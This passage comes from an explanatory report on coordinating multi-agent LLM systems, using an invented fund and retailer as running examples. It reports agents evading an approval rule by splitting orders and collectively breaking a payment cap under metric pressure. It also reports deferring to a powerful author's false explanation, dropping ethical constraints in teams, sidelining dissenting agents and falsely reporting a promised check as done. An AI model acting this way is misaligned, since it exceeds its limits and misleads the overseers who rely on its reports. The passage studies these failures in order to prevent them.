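| Addition to the brief | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| **Goal:** "We are deciding whether to buy the shares. Find out what Arden must repay before the end of 2027." | The agent reports total debt and ignores when it falls due |
| **Limits:** "Include loans, bonds, leases and guarantees. Leave out credit ratings, which the news agent is covering." | Leases and guarantees fall into a gap, or two agents look up the ratings |
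| **Sources:** "Use the 2025 annual report and the half-year report for 2026, including the notes." | The agent relies on a website's summary, or on accounts that are out of date |
| **Format:** "Return one row per debt, with the lender, amount, due date and page number." | The orchestrator gets a paragraph that it can't add up or check |
| **Units and dates:** "Give amounts in millions of US dollars, as at 30 June 2026." | The agent mixes currencies, or adds December's loans to June's |
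| **Decisions already taken:** "Count leases as debt, as we do for every company." | Arden looks riskier or safer than its rivals only because the fund counted differently |
| **When to stop:** "Stop when the total matches the balance sheet, or after 15 tool calls. If a figure is missing, write 'not found'." | The agent searches indefinitely or makes up a number |

The line on units matters because companies often report in thousands. Debts of 412,000 in Arden's accounts would then mean $412 million, but an agent that assumes the figure is in millions will report $412 billion.

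The instruction to write "not found" for a missing figure matters because agents often don't ask for missing information. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a test with incomplete requests, in which models tended to make up plausible values for the missing details when they should have asked for them. In many systems a worker can't ask during its task, because the orchestrator waits for it to finish. If the worker writes "not found", the orchestrator can at least identify which figure is missing.

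Other lines in the brief address fairly common failures. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports the MAST study's breakdown of failures in about 1,600 traces. Agents that didn't know when to stop accounted for 12.4%, agents that disobeyed the task's specification for 11.8%, and agents that failed to ask for clarification for 6.8%. Clearer briefs won't remove all of these, since an agent can disobey a clear specification. Meiklejohn expects rewritten instructions to help with badly specified roles, but he thinks failures between agents need changes to the system's structure, because agents are poor at judging what others need to know.

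Anthropic also put rules about effort in the lead agent's instructions. Finding a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison might need two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten workers with clearly divided jobs. These are rules of thumb for one system in 2025, but similar limits would have stopped it from assigning 50 workers to a simple question.

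A brief can also be too detailed. Yan found that the instructions from Cognition's manager agents tended to be, and that this backfired when the manager had too little information about the code. If the fund's orchestrator tells the filings agent to take the debts from page 84, the agent may copy the wrong table when the new report has different page numbers. It is safer to specify the result and let the worker choose the method, except where the method matters, as with the choice of sources. The manager agents also wrote instructions as if their child agents could see everything they could. This mistake is easy to miss, because a phrase such as "use the same method as before" is clear to an agent that has the earlier work in its context.

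Information can also get lost when workers return their results. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, and Anthropic both compare passing work between agents to a game of telephone. Anthropic's partial remedy is to have workers save their full output to a file and send the lead agent a short reference to it. The filings agent could save the complete debt table and return the total with the table's location, so that the portfolio agent can read the table instead of the orchestrator's summary.

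### Training an orchestrator to divide the work

Most developers get an orchestrator to delegate well by rewriting its instructions, but Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained one to do so. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company's technical report on the model of that name, describes Agent Swarm, a system in which the orchestrator decides whether to create workers, how many to create and what to tell them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such methods, found no other industrial system whose developer had publicly disclosed training its orchestrator in this way.

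The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. Moonshot updated only the orchestrator, because a failed run could result from a bad division of the task or a bad worker, and a right answer doesn't prove that every worker did its job. Keeping the workers fixed makes the training more stable, and the orchestrator has to learn to get good results from the workers it has.

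Rewarding only the final answer could lead to what the report calls *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator ends up doing everything itself. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it scores 0.6 when it works alone and 0.5 when it delegates, because its early briefs are clumsy. Training then favours working alone, and the orchestrator never gets enough practice at delegating to reach the 0.8 it could eventually score. Moonshot therefore added a reward for creating workers. In this example, a bonus of 0.2 would raise the score for clumsy delegation to 0.7, above the 0.6 for working alone.

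A bonus for creating workers invites a different failure, *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator creates many workers without dividing the task in any meaningful way. Moonshot added another term, for the share of subtasks that the workers complete. The full reward is

*r* = λ₁ · *r*(parallel) + λ₂ · *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

where the last term measures how well the system did the whole task. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so in the end only the result counts. That tapering is important, because the completion term is a weak safeguard. A worker with a trivial job will finish it, so an orchestrator could collect both bonuses by handing out easy and useless subtasks.

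Moonshot also changed how it counted steps. In each stage *t* of a run, the orchestrator takes *m*ₜ steps (usually one) and worker *i* takes *s*ᵢ,ₜ steps. The count of *critical steps* includes only the slowest worker in each stage:

critical steps = Σₜ (*m*ₜ + maxᵢ *s*ᵢ,ₜ)

If a stage has 60 steps of work and one worker gets 30 while three others get 10 each, the stage counts as 31. If all four get 15, it counts as 16, so an even division does better. But if the orchestrator adds ten pointless workers with 15 steps each, the stage still counts as 16, even though the total work has risen from 60 steps to 210. The survey says this measure penalises false parallelism, but the formula neither rewards nor penalises pointless workers, and the customer still pays for their tokens.

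The training tasks favoured division because they included wide searches, work on long documents and bulk downloads that a single agent would struggle to complete within its step limit. The prompts never told the orchestrator to work in parallel, but both accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose during training.

On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for Kimi K2.5 as a single agent. On WideSearch, which tests collecting long lists of facts, the swarm scored 79.0% against 72.7%, and it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. On a test that Moonshot designed to reward parallel work, it scored 58.3% against 41.6%.

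Much of the swarm's 17.8-point lead on BrowseComp seems to come from the single agent's context window filling up. When Moonshot discarded the accumulated history at that point, the single agent scored 74.9%, which cut the lead to 3.5 points. These comparisons also don't separate the effect of training the orchestrator from the effect of having many workers. And none of the three tests resembles the Minecraft task, on which dividing the work did the most harm, so they provide little evidence about whether the orchestrator has learned when *not* to divide.

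A later comparison, *SwarmBench* (2026), suggests that Kimi K2.5 learned to create workers better than it learned to save time. The comparison tested several models as orchestrators and measured how many workers ran at once and how much time this saved over running them one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Workers that wait for one another or repeat each other's searches increase the number running without saving time.

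Moonshot has since enlarged the system. According to its help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the version built on Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, can run up to 300 workers at once, compared with 100 for K2.5, and the swarm now uses the newer Kimi K3. Moonshot also says that a swarm task costs several times as much as an ordinary agent task.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the post that launched the newer model, reports a BrowseComp score of 90.4% with a context window of a million tokens and no special handling of the history. A single agent apparently achieved this score, which is well above the K2.5 swarm's, so a better model with a larger context window may have removed much of the need for a team on that test. Moonshot also warns that K3, whose training emphasised long, difficult tasks, can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when the user's intention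 is unclear. It advises developers who need firm boundaries to write them into the instructions. If the fund used K3 as its orchestrator and asked it to "deal with our exposure to Arden", the fund would need to say whether that meant writing a report or selling the shares.

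## Setting each agent's objective and limits

A clear and complete brief can still give an agent an objective that harms the whole system, a problem called conflicting objectives. Agents with the right objective can also harm the system if nobody has planned how their actions fit together, which is called miscoordination.

### Telling the two problems apart

Suppose the invented fund may hold at most $40 million in bank shares, and rising prices have taken its holding to $50 million. Both portfolio agents notice the excess, and each sells $10 million to remove it, which leaves the fund $10 million under its limit. This is miscoordination, because neither agent gained from the extra sale and either would have held back if it had known the other was selling. Two agents that spend the same cash make a similar mistake.

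Both agents already have the right objective, but they also need a rule about who acts. The orchestrator could give the whole sale to one agent, or tell each to sell $5 million. Without a rule, holding back is no safer than selling. If each agent leaves the sale to the other, the fund stays $10 million over, and if each tosses a coin to decide whether to sell, exactly one of them sells only half the time. The rule also has to change when the system does. If the fund adds a third portfolio agent and it too sells $5 million, the fund ends up $5 million under.

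Now suppose the fund expects bank shares to keep rising and judges each agent by the profit on its own shares. The agents' objectives then conflict, because each does better if the other does the selling. An agent that learns the other is about to sell has even more reason to keep its own shares, so sharing their plans doesn't fix this.

A rough way to tell the problems apart is to ask whether an agent would correct itself if it knew what the others were doing. If it would, it lacks a plan or some information; otherwise, the fault is probably in its objective.

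### A calculation with two assets

An agent can harm the whole system by doing well on a measure that looks sensible. Suppose the fund gives each portfolio agent one asset and asks it to earn the best return for the risk it takes. In this example, whose numbers are also invented, each asset is expected to return 6% a year more than cash (its expected excess return, μ). The standard deviation of its yearly returns (its volatility, σ) is 20%. The correlation between the assets' returns, ρ, is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. Whatever the agents don't invest stays in cash.

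The fund values a portfolio by subtracting a penalty for risk from the expected excess return:

value = expected excess return − (γ ÷ 2) × variance

Variance is volatility squared, and γ is the fund's risk aversion. With γ at 5, the penalty is 2.5 times the variance.

An agent that puts a share *w* of the fund's money into its asset expects an excess return of *w*μ with a variance of *w*²σ². Increasing *w* slightly adds return at the rate μ and adds to the penalty at the rate γσ²*w*. The agent does best where the two rates are equal:

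*w* = μ ÷ (γσ²) = 0.06 ÷ (5 × 0.04) = 30%

Both agents reach this answer, so together they invest 60% of the fund. But the variance of the two holdings together is

*w*₁²σ² + *w*₂²σ² + 2ρ*w*₁*w*₂σ²

and neither agent's measure includes the last term, which is the extra risk from two assets that tend to fall at the same time. An optimiser that chose both holdings would include it and invest less in each:

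*w* = μ ÷ (γσ²(1 + ρ)) = 0.06 ÷ (5 × 0.04 × 1.8) = 16.7%

| | Agents optimise separately | One optimiser chooses both |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the fund in each asset | 30% | 16.7% |
| Expected excess return | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Portfolio volatility | 11.4% | 6.3% |
| Penalty for risk | 3.24% | 1.00% |
| Risk-adjusted value | 0.36% | 1.00% |

The separate agents earn more on average, but they take so much extra risk that the fund loses nearly two thirds of the value it could have had. Their own scores don't reflect this loss. Each agent's holding, taken alone, is worth 0.90%, so the two scores add up to 1.80%, five times what the fund gets. If one agent cut its holding to 16.7% to help the fund, its own score would fall to 0.72%.

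For two assets like these, separate agents capture 1 − ρ² of the possible value, where ρ is the correlation between the assets. That is 36% when the correlation is 0.8, 91% when it is 0.3, and all of it when the assets are uncorrelated. More agents make the problem worse. With three such assets and three agents, the value is −1.62%, so the fund would be better off holding only cash.

### What investment firms learned

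Investment firms faced this problem earlier, when they divided a portfolio among several human managers. William Sharpe's presidential address to the American Finance Association, *Decentralized Investment Management* (1980), was about this practice. *The Efficiency of Decentralized Investment Management Systems* (Jones, 1981) showed that dividing a portfolio is efficient only if the assets' returns move together in certain restricted ways. Otherwise, the resulting portfolio is generally worse than one chosen centrally. In the paper's two-asset example, the returns must be uncorrelated.

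In *Optimal decentralized investment management* (2008), Jules van Binsbergen, Michael Brandt and Ralph Koijen model a chief investment officer who splits money among managers, each of whom picks assets within one class. Besides the lost diversification, they study two other conflicts. The officer can't observe how much risk each manager is willing to take, and the managers may plan over a different period from the firm. As a remedy, they propose that the firm judge each manager's return against an *unconditional* benchmark, a reference portfolio that doesn't change with market conditions.

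A simplified version works in the two-asset example. If the fund scores an agent on the difference between its portfolio and a benchmark, the agent will hold whatever the benchmark holds of the asset plus another 30%. To bring the agent's holding down to 16.7%, the fund must set the benchmark's holding to minus 13.3%, which means betting against the asset. This recovers the whole loss without the agents exchanging any messages.

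The benchmark's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the estimates used to set it. If the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and nobody changes the benchmark, the agents still hold 16.7% each, for a value of 1.28%. The best possible value is now 1.38%, and the agents would have achieved 1.26% without a benchmark, so the benchmark adds only 0.02 percentage points.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that uncertainty about the managers' appetite for risk raises both the loss from decentralisation and the value of a well-designed benchmark. This could matter a great deal for language-model agents, because an agent told to use a risk aversion of 5 may not act on it. An agent that behaved as if its risk aversion were 2.5 would want 60% of the fund in its asset, and the benchmark would reduce that only to 46.7%. A cruder remedy is to give every agent a smaller risk budget than it would have working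 alone, as pension funds with several managers appear to do.

### When agents respond to each other's measures

The two portfolio agents each settle on 30%, but agents that can obstruct each other may never settle. In Reid and colleagues' hypothetical retailer, the stock agent and the cash agent keep countering each other until the stock agent starts splitting its orders so that each stays below the $10,000 approval threshold.

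Each response is reasonable by the agent's own measure but makes the other agent's next response more damaging. Suppose the stock agent needs $45,000 of goods and the supplier gives a 4% discount on large orders. Splitting the purchase into five orders of $9,000 avoids the approval rule but loses the $1,800 discount.

The approval rule fails because it applies to each order and not to the month's total. A rule on the total would stop the order-splitting but not the conflict behind it. Reid and colleagues expect such conflicts to be worst among agents that deal with one another for a long time and can adapt. They also warn that an agent may withhold information that would help another agent, or leave work for others to do. They do not measure how often any of this happens.

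### Experiments with language-model agents

The theory about human managers assumes that people pursue whatever their employer rewards. A language-model agent's objective is usually a few sentences in its instructions, sometimes with a score that it reads after acting. How strongly this objective influences the agent has to be tested by experiment.

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that share work inside a simulated company, is the most direct test. In one of its five settings, a customer played by a language model contacts five agents in turn, responsible for support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation. The customer asks each for compensation without mentioning earlier payments. Each agent can pay up to $20 without approval, but the company's handbook allows only $40 per customer per quarter, and nothing in the software enforces that cap.

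The agents' performance measures encourage them to pay customers. A payment above a threshold of $10 to $15 adds two points to a customer-satisfaction score out of five, while paying nothing subtracts one. The agents are supposed to close each case within six to ten simulated minutes, and checking the customer's payment history takes six.

In 47 of 60 runs (78%), the agents together broke the cap although every payment was within the $20 limit. All ten language models broke it in at least two of their six runs, and five broke it every time. Stronger pressure, including warnings from a manager, raised the rate from 70% to 87% and the average total paid from $63 to $72. The milder version still had satisfaction scores and time targets, so the experiment doesn't show what the agents would do without them. All the runs divided the work among several roles, so it also doesn't show whether a single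 agent serving the same customer would have kept to the cap.

It does give good evidence that seeing the total is not enough to keep agents within the cap. In 33 of the 48 runs that exceeded the cap in any way, the agent that crossed it already had the earlier payments in its context. In one run, the payments had reached exactly $40 when the billing agent read the total and paid another $10. The service-recovery agent then read that the total was $50 and paid $15. Ma and colleagues call this informed noncompliance, but that may be too strong, because an agent can read the total without knowing the cap. The agent that crossed the cap had searched the company's policies in only 6 of the 48 runs, so many of the agents may never have seen the rule they were breaking. That would be a failure of the brief as well as of the objective.

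Agents that share an objective can also overlook a constraint. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using tasks that set a business goal against ethical constraints. In one task, a software team had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. In ten other tasks, a team of consultants wrote business proposals, such as how to raise a bank's profits.

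On average, the teams met the business goals better but followed the developer's published principles of behaviour less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Some single agents refused the task, but the gap was still 2.27 points among proposals that attempted it. Another language model assigned these scores, although human raters who assessed 74 proposals found the same gap. Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model behaves this way. They attribute the gap partly to agents that concentrated on a narrow subtask and dropped constraints that applied to the whole task.

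These agents weren't competing with one another. The constraint applied to all of them, but no single agent was responsible for meeting it. The fund could lose track of a limit on total risk in the same way, even if every agent sincerely pursued the fund's return.

### Comparing the remedies

The two-asset example gives a first comparison of some possible remedies. The table assumes that the estimates of return, volatility and correlation are right and that the agents respond exactly as intended.

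| Arrangement | Share of the fund in each asset | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent pursues its own result | 30% and 30% | 0.36% |
| Each agent gives equal weight to its own result and the fund's | 21.4% and 21.4% | 0.92% |
| Each agent pursues the fund's result and knows the other's plan | 16.7% and 16.7% | 1.00% |
| The fund charges each agent 2.67% a year on its holding | 16.7% and 16.7% | 1.00% |
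| The fund limits each agent to 20% | 20% and 20% | 0.96% |
| The fund limits the total to 33.3%, first come, first served | 30% and 3.3% | 0.93% |

Every remedy recovers most of the loss, even the crude ones. The practical differences lie in what each remedy requires and how it fails.

### A shared objective

Giving both agents the fund's result as their objective removes the conflict, but it brings back the coordination problem. Each agent's best holding is now 0.30 − 0.8 × the other's holding. If both start at 30% and each adjusts fully to what the other holds, both cut to 6%, far below the ideal 16.7%. Each then sees the other holding only 6%, so both go up to 25.2%, and then down to 9.8%. They are repeating the mistake with the bank shares. If each moves only halfway to its new target, they go from 30% to 18% and then to 16.8%, which is close to the ideal. With three agents making full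 adjustments, the swings would grow each time.

A shared objective therefore requires agents to communicate and to have a rule for who adjusts when. It also makes individual performance harder to judge, because an agent that contributes nothing gets the same score as the others. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a compromise in which each agent's payoff combines its own result with the team's. In the two-asset example, weighting the two results equally recovers most of the loss and still gives the fund some information about each agent.

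Language-model agents may also fail to act on a shared objective. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines this in a deliberately easy setting. Each agent earns revenue from the tasks it submits but is instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue. Sending another agent useful information neither raises nor lowers the sender's own revenue, so the instruction is its only reason to help. The fund's filings agent is in a similar position when it finds a fact that only the news agent needs. Its brief should therefore include passing on such facts.

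### Internal prices

With internal prices, an agent keeps its own objective but pays for the harm it does to the others. In the two-asset example, each dollar that one agent invests makes the other's holding riskier for the fund. The right charge is

γρσ²*w* = 5 × 0.8 × 0.04 × 0.167 = 2.67% a year

where *w* is the other agent's ideal holding. After the charge, an asset that returns 6% is worth only 3.33% to the agent, which then chooses 16.7% by itself. No money leaves the fund, since the charge exists only in the agent's score. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens* calls such rewards and penalties transfers, and their purpose is to make helping the team each agent's best choice.

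The retailer could do the same. If holding an extra item costs $2 a month and a lost sale costs $10, it could charge the stock agent $2 a month for each extra item and credit it with $10 for each sale the extra stock saves. The stock agent should then add an item only if the chance of selling it that month is above 20%, which would remove the reason for its conflict with the cash agent.

With prices, agents don't have to keep track of one another's plans, but whoever sets the price still needs enough information to do so. A charge based on the current holdings of 30% would be 4.8%, and both agents would again cut to 6%. If the price depends on what agents report, their reports may also be inaccurate. In another of their settings, Ma and colleagues had an orchestrator choose a contract reviewer based on the candidates' own descriptions of their abilities. In 149 of 240 runs, it did not choose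 the only reviewer with access to the policies needed for the job. This setting didn't involve prices, but a fund that gave scarce cash to whichever agent claimed the highest expected return would rely on the same kind of self-assessment. There seems to be little direct evidence on internal prices among language-model agents.

### Limits on each agent and on the total

Limits don't depend on the agents having the right objectives. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), which proposes a manager agent for mixed teams of people and AI, distinguishes hard constraints, which must always hold, from soft ones, which an agent can break at a penalty. An agent under a soft constraint can weigh the penalty against what it would gain by breaking the constraint. A hard constraint is safer when a breach would be unacceptable, provided that software blocks any action that would break it.

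Limits on each agent don't control the total unless they are very tight. The five service agents could pay $20 each, for a total of $100, when the cap is $40. Limiting each to $8 would guarantee the cap, but a payment has to reach $10 to $15 to improve the satisfaction score. It is better to keep the $20 limit and have the payment tool also check the total.

Ma and colleagues show that changing a workflow's controls can keep agents within the cap. One AI agent diagnosed the failure from the record of a run, another rewrote the controls, and a third reviewed the changes. In 20 new runs, the service agents never exceeded the cap. This is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be about 16%, and the retest used only one language model. The auditing agent also reported other problems in nine of the 20 runs.

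The main drawbacks of a limit on the total are that the agents need an up-to-date record of what the others have used and a rule for sharing what remains. A first-come, first-served rule gives the faster agent 30% and the slower one 3.3%. In the two-asset example this wastes little because the assets are so similar, but it could waste much more if the slower agent had the better investment.

Limits also leave a bad objective in place. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) tested a single agent that set prices under an instruction to maximise sales volume. The agent lost $99,090 in 52 weeks. With hard limits on its profit margins, it made $658,000 but kept proposing large discounts, which the limits reduced to barely profitable ones. When it also had a tool that predicted the long-term effects of its prices, it made $1.51 million, more than twice as much. That result depended on the agent disregarding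 its instruction to pursue volume, which a company might not want agents to do regularly.

### An arbiter

An arbiter is an agent or person with the authority to settle conflicts for the good of the whole system. In the fund, the orchestrator could collect both agents' proposals, calculate the joint risk and set both holdings at 16.7%. Arbitration handles conflicts that nobody foresaw, which a fixed price or limit may not. But it delays every decision the arbiter has to make, and the arbiter needs much of the information that dividing the task was meant to spare it.

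An arbiter can settle only the conflicts that reach it. The service agents' arbiter was a finance agent told to reject requests by default, but it reviewed only payments above $20, so the payments that broke the cap never needed its approval. The fund's risk agent would have the same weakness if it reviewed only large trades.

The other agents' objectives can also affect what they report. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) gave language models identical scenarios with and without an instruction to pursue profit. With the instruction, the models rated the problems as less severe and were 13.9 percentage points less likely to escalate them to the company's board. An equally forceful instruction to pursue safety had no comparable effect. So an agent judged on profit shouldn't decide which risks to report to the arbiter. The fund should have software send the risk agent every trade that meets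 a fixed condition, such as one that brings use of a shared limit above 80%.

Even a good objection may have no effect if the other agents can ignore it. In the consulting teams that Shen and colleagues studied, some agents refused to take part in a proposal. The others stopped emailing them and carried on. Adding a simple review step did not close the ethics gap. A risk agent that can only send messages could be ignored in the same way. The execution agent's software has to require the risk agent's approval before an order can be placed.

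Giving the arbiter that much power is also risky. Ma and colleagues tested how agents reviewed a false explanation for a computer outage. The reviewers publicly endorsed it in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern, and in 20% when it came from a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance rating. They also looked at less of the evidence when it came from the vice-president. The fund's agents might be equally reluctant to question an orchestrator that sets their objectives and scores their work. Having them submit their evidence before they see the orchestrator's view would be safer.

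## Letting agents work on shared data at the same time

Agents with sound objectives and clear limits can still break those limits if the data they rely on changes while they are deciding what to do. *Shared state* is any data or resource that several agents read or change, such as a file, a cash balance or a fund's holdings. Database programmers have dealt with errors caused by shared state for decades, and most of their solutions also work for language-model agents. But these agents take much longer than ordinary programs to act on what they read, and they don't reliably follow the rules for sharing.

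### An overdrawn account

Suppose the invented fund's two portfolio agents, A and B, share an account that holds $100,000. Each wants to buy $70,000 of shares.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Cash in the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads the balance | | $100,000 |
| 10:00:10 | | Reads the balance | $100,000 |
| 10:01:00 | Buys $70,000 of shares | | $30,000 |
| 10:01:20 | | Buys $70,000 of shares | −$40,000 |

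Both agents checked that they could afford their purchases, but B relied on a *stale read*, a figure that was correct when B read it and had changed by the time B acted. The old balance also stays in B's history as text that nothing updates, so B may keep using it for later decisions. Software can be out of date too, as when the trading firm Knight Capital ran different versions of a program on different servers in 2012.

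Whether the fund notices the overdraft depends on how it records the balance. If its software subtracts each purchase from the current figure, the record shows −$40,000 and the problem is visible. If each agent instead works out the new balance itself and saves it, A saves $30,000, then B saves $30,000, overwriting A's entry. This is a *lost update*. The record now shows $30,000 in an account that is $40,000 overdrawn, and a third agent might try to spend that $30,000.

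Lost updates also happen in documents. The filings agent and the news agent might both open the fund's notes on Arden Tools. The filings agent adds an entry about a lawsuit and saves the file. The news agent then adds a change of management to its older copy and saves that, which overwrites the lawsuit entry without giving either agent an error message.

### Repeated orders, deadlocks and half-finished trades

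A *duplicated action* often starts with a lost reply. The execution agent orders $70,000 of Arden shares and the broker buys them, but the confirmation never arrives. The agent assumes the order failed and sends it again, so the fund ends up with $140,000 of shares.

Ordinary software attaches an identifier to each request so that the recipient can ignore a second copy. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a language model writes a new request each time it tries. The first order might be for 700 shares at $100 and the second for "$70,000 of Arden", so identifiers calculated from the text would differ. The fund's software should therefore create the identifier when the risk agent approves the trade, and use the same one for every attempt. This also helps when the software restarts a crashed agent from a saved state, because the agent may not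 remember what it did after that state was saved and can repeat a payment.

Locks can cause *deadlock*, in which agents wait for each other and none can continue. A lock gives one agent exclusive use of a record until the agent releases it. Suppose A locks the cash record while B locks the record of how many bank shares the fund may still buy. If each then needs the record the other has locked, they are deadlocked. Requiring every agent to lock the cash record first prevents this, because B couldn't hold the second record while waiting for the cash record. A time limit on locks also ends the wait, but an agent may not detect that it has lost its lock, so the software must reject anything that agent then tries to save.

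A *partly completed transaction* is a set of linked steps that stops in the middle. Suppose the fund buys $70,000 of Arden shares and plans to bet $70,000 against a rival's shares, so that the fund gains if Arden does better than the rival, whatever the market does. The first order succeeds, but the broker rejects the second. If the whole market then falls 10%, the fund loses about $7,000, which the second order would have roughly offset.

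### Why slow agents collide more often

The longer an agent takes between reading data and acting on it, the more likely another agent is to change the data in the meantime. Suppose agent B spends from a shared account at random moments, ten times an hour on average. If agent A acts *t* hours after reading the balance, the chance that B has spent something in between is 1 − e^(−10*t*).

An ordinary program might act a hundredth of a second after reading the balance, so its chance of acting on an old balance is about 1 in 36,000. The chance is 15% for a language model that takes a minute to act and 57% for one that takes five minutes. If nine other agents each spend at B's rate, the chance is 78% even for a model that takes one minute.

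Not every change causes an overdraft, since the remaining cash may still be enough. But the calculation assumes that the agents act independently. Agents that react to the same news will tend to spend at the same time, which makes collisions more likely than calculated.

### Reserving the cash first

The best way to prevent conflicts over cash is probably to reserve it. When A is ready to buy, it asks the account software to hold $70,000. The software checks the balance and sets the money aside in one step that no other request can interrupt. When B asks for $70,000, the software rejects the request and reports that $30,000 is available. B can make a smaller purchase or wait.

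The reservation step takes only milliseconds, so the agents can reason for as long as they need before and after it. The execution software must reject any order without a valid reservation. Otherwise, an agent that skips this step can still overdraw the account.

A reservation also needs an expiry time, in case the agent crashes or abandons the trade. Until then the money is tied up, so an agent that reserves cash before an hour of research could prevent the other agent from making a good trade. It should wait to reserve until it has a definite proposal. If the share price might move before the order goes through, it can reserve a little extra, say $71,400 in total, and the software can release whatever isn't spent.

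### Locks

A could instead lock the whole account, read the balance, decide, buy and release the lock. B would wait until A releases the lock, then read the correct balance of $30,000. But B would also have to wait while A is deciding. If each agent holds the lock for five minutes, the fund can make at most 12 purchases an hour, however many agents it runs.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had groups of agents write software together. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) describes a first design in which agents of equal rank claimed tasks through a shared file protected by a lock. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. *Towards self-driving codebases*, also by Lin, gives a range of one to three.

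The agents also misused the lock. They held it too long or forgot to release it, tried to take it when they already had it, and sometimes changed the file without locking it at all. Giving them more instructions didn't help. Agents can ignore a lock that depends on their cooperation, so it is safer to let software take the lock, make the change and release it without involving the model.

### Version checks

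With a version check, neither agent waits for the other. The account record has a version number, say 7, and both agents read it along with the balance. A asks the software to deduct $70,000 only if the record is still at version 7. The software makes the deduction and changes the number to 8. B's request also names version 7, so it fails, and B has to read the new balance and decide again.

This protects the account only if each agent deducts the money before placing its order. If B bought its shares first and then tried to update the balance, the check would fail only after the account was overdrawn.

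Version checks also waste work, because the agent has to redo its reasoning after each failure. If B spent ten times an hour, an agent that needed five minutes per decision would need 2.3 attempts on average. Some of those failures would be unnecessary, because the $70,000 purchase would still be affordable if B had spent only $5,000. For cash, it is better for the software to check that at least $70,000 remains than to check that nothing has changed.

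Cursor replaced its locks with version checks, which Lin found simpler and more robust. With version checks, though, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the project as a whole. Cursor then had some agents plan and others carry out single tasks, which Lin credits with solving most of the coordination problems. So a lack of clear ownership caused part of the trouble that had seemed to come from locking. However, Cursor's posts describe its own product and don't include a controlled comparison of the designs.

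### Separate working copies

In programming, each agent usually gets its own copy of the files, and software merges the changes later. If the fund did this with its portfolio plans, A and B could each add a $70,000 purchase to their own copy. Merging the copies would show $140,000 of purchases against $100,000 of cash before any money had moved. This works only for plans, because agents spending from separate copies of the balance would still be drawing on the same cash.

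The merge also has to check that the combined plan stays within the available cash. If A and B add different companies on different lines of the plan, a program that looks only for overlapping edits will find no conflict, even though the purchases together exceed the cash.

Programming agents run into the same difficulty. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent had to add one feature to the same program. The two features were compatible but usually required changes to the same or related code. The agents worked in separate copies of the program and could message each other at any time. When both had finished, the researchers merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they also asked a single agent to add both features.

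Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs. Messages between agents significantly reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but didn't significantly improve the success rate, even though agents used as much as 20% of their steps for messaging. The conflict rate was 29.4% when an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5% otherwise. In one failed case, two agents agreed which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use, so their changes merged without conflict but didn't work.

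Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had heard what its partner was doing but carried on as though the partner's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check wasn't in the merged code. Its partner couldn't have known, because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. In the remaining 26%, agents failed to share information or answer questions. It would be more reliable for agents to send each other the lines they have changed, or to let their partners run tests on them.

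In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks were evidently much easier than the full set. If each extra agent also brought an extra feature, as the design of the main test suggests, success would have fallen somewhat anyway. Assuming the features succeeded independently, a 68.6% success rate for two implies about 83% for each, and therefore 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, so adding agents probably did some harm of its own.

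The experiment is a demanding test of separate copies because no agent could repair the merged program. It also used models from 2025. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes a project at Anthropic in which agents did merge one another's work. Sixteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, with no orchestrator, wrote a C compiler intended to compile Linux, a large operating system. Each agent had its own copy of the code and claimed a task by creating a small text file. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

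This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, since each agent could fix a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler known to work. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel ran, the bug wasn't in that selection. If it failed, the test could switch some of the selected files to GCC to narrow the search. Different agents could then find and fix bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and these needed further tests.

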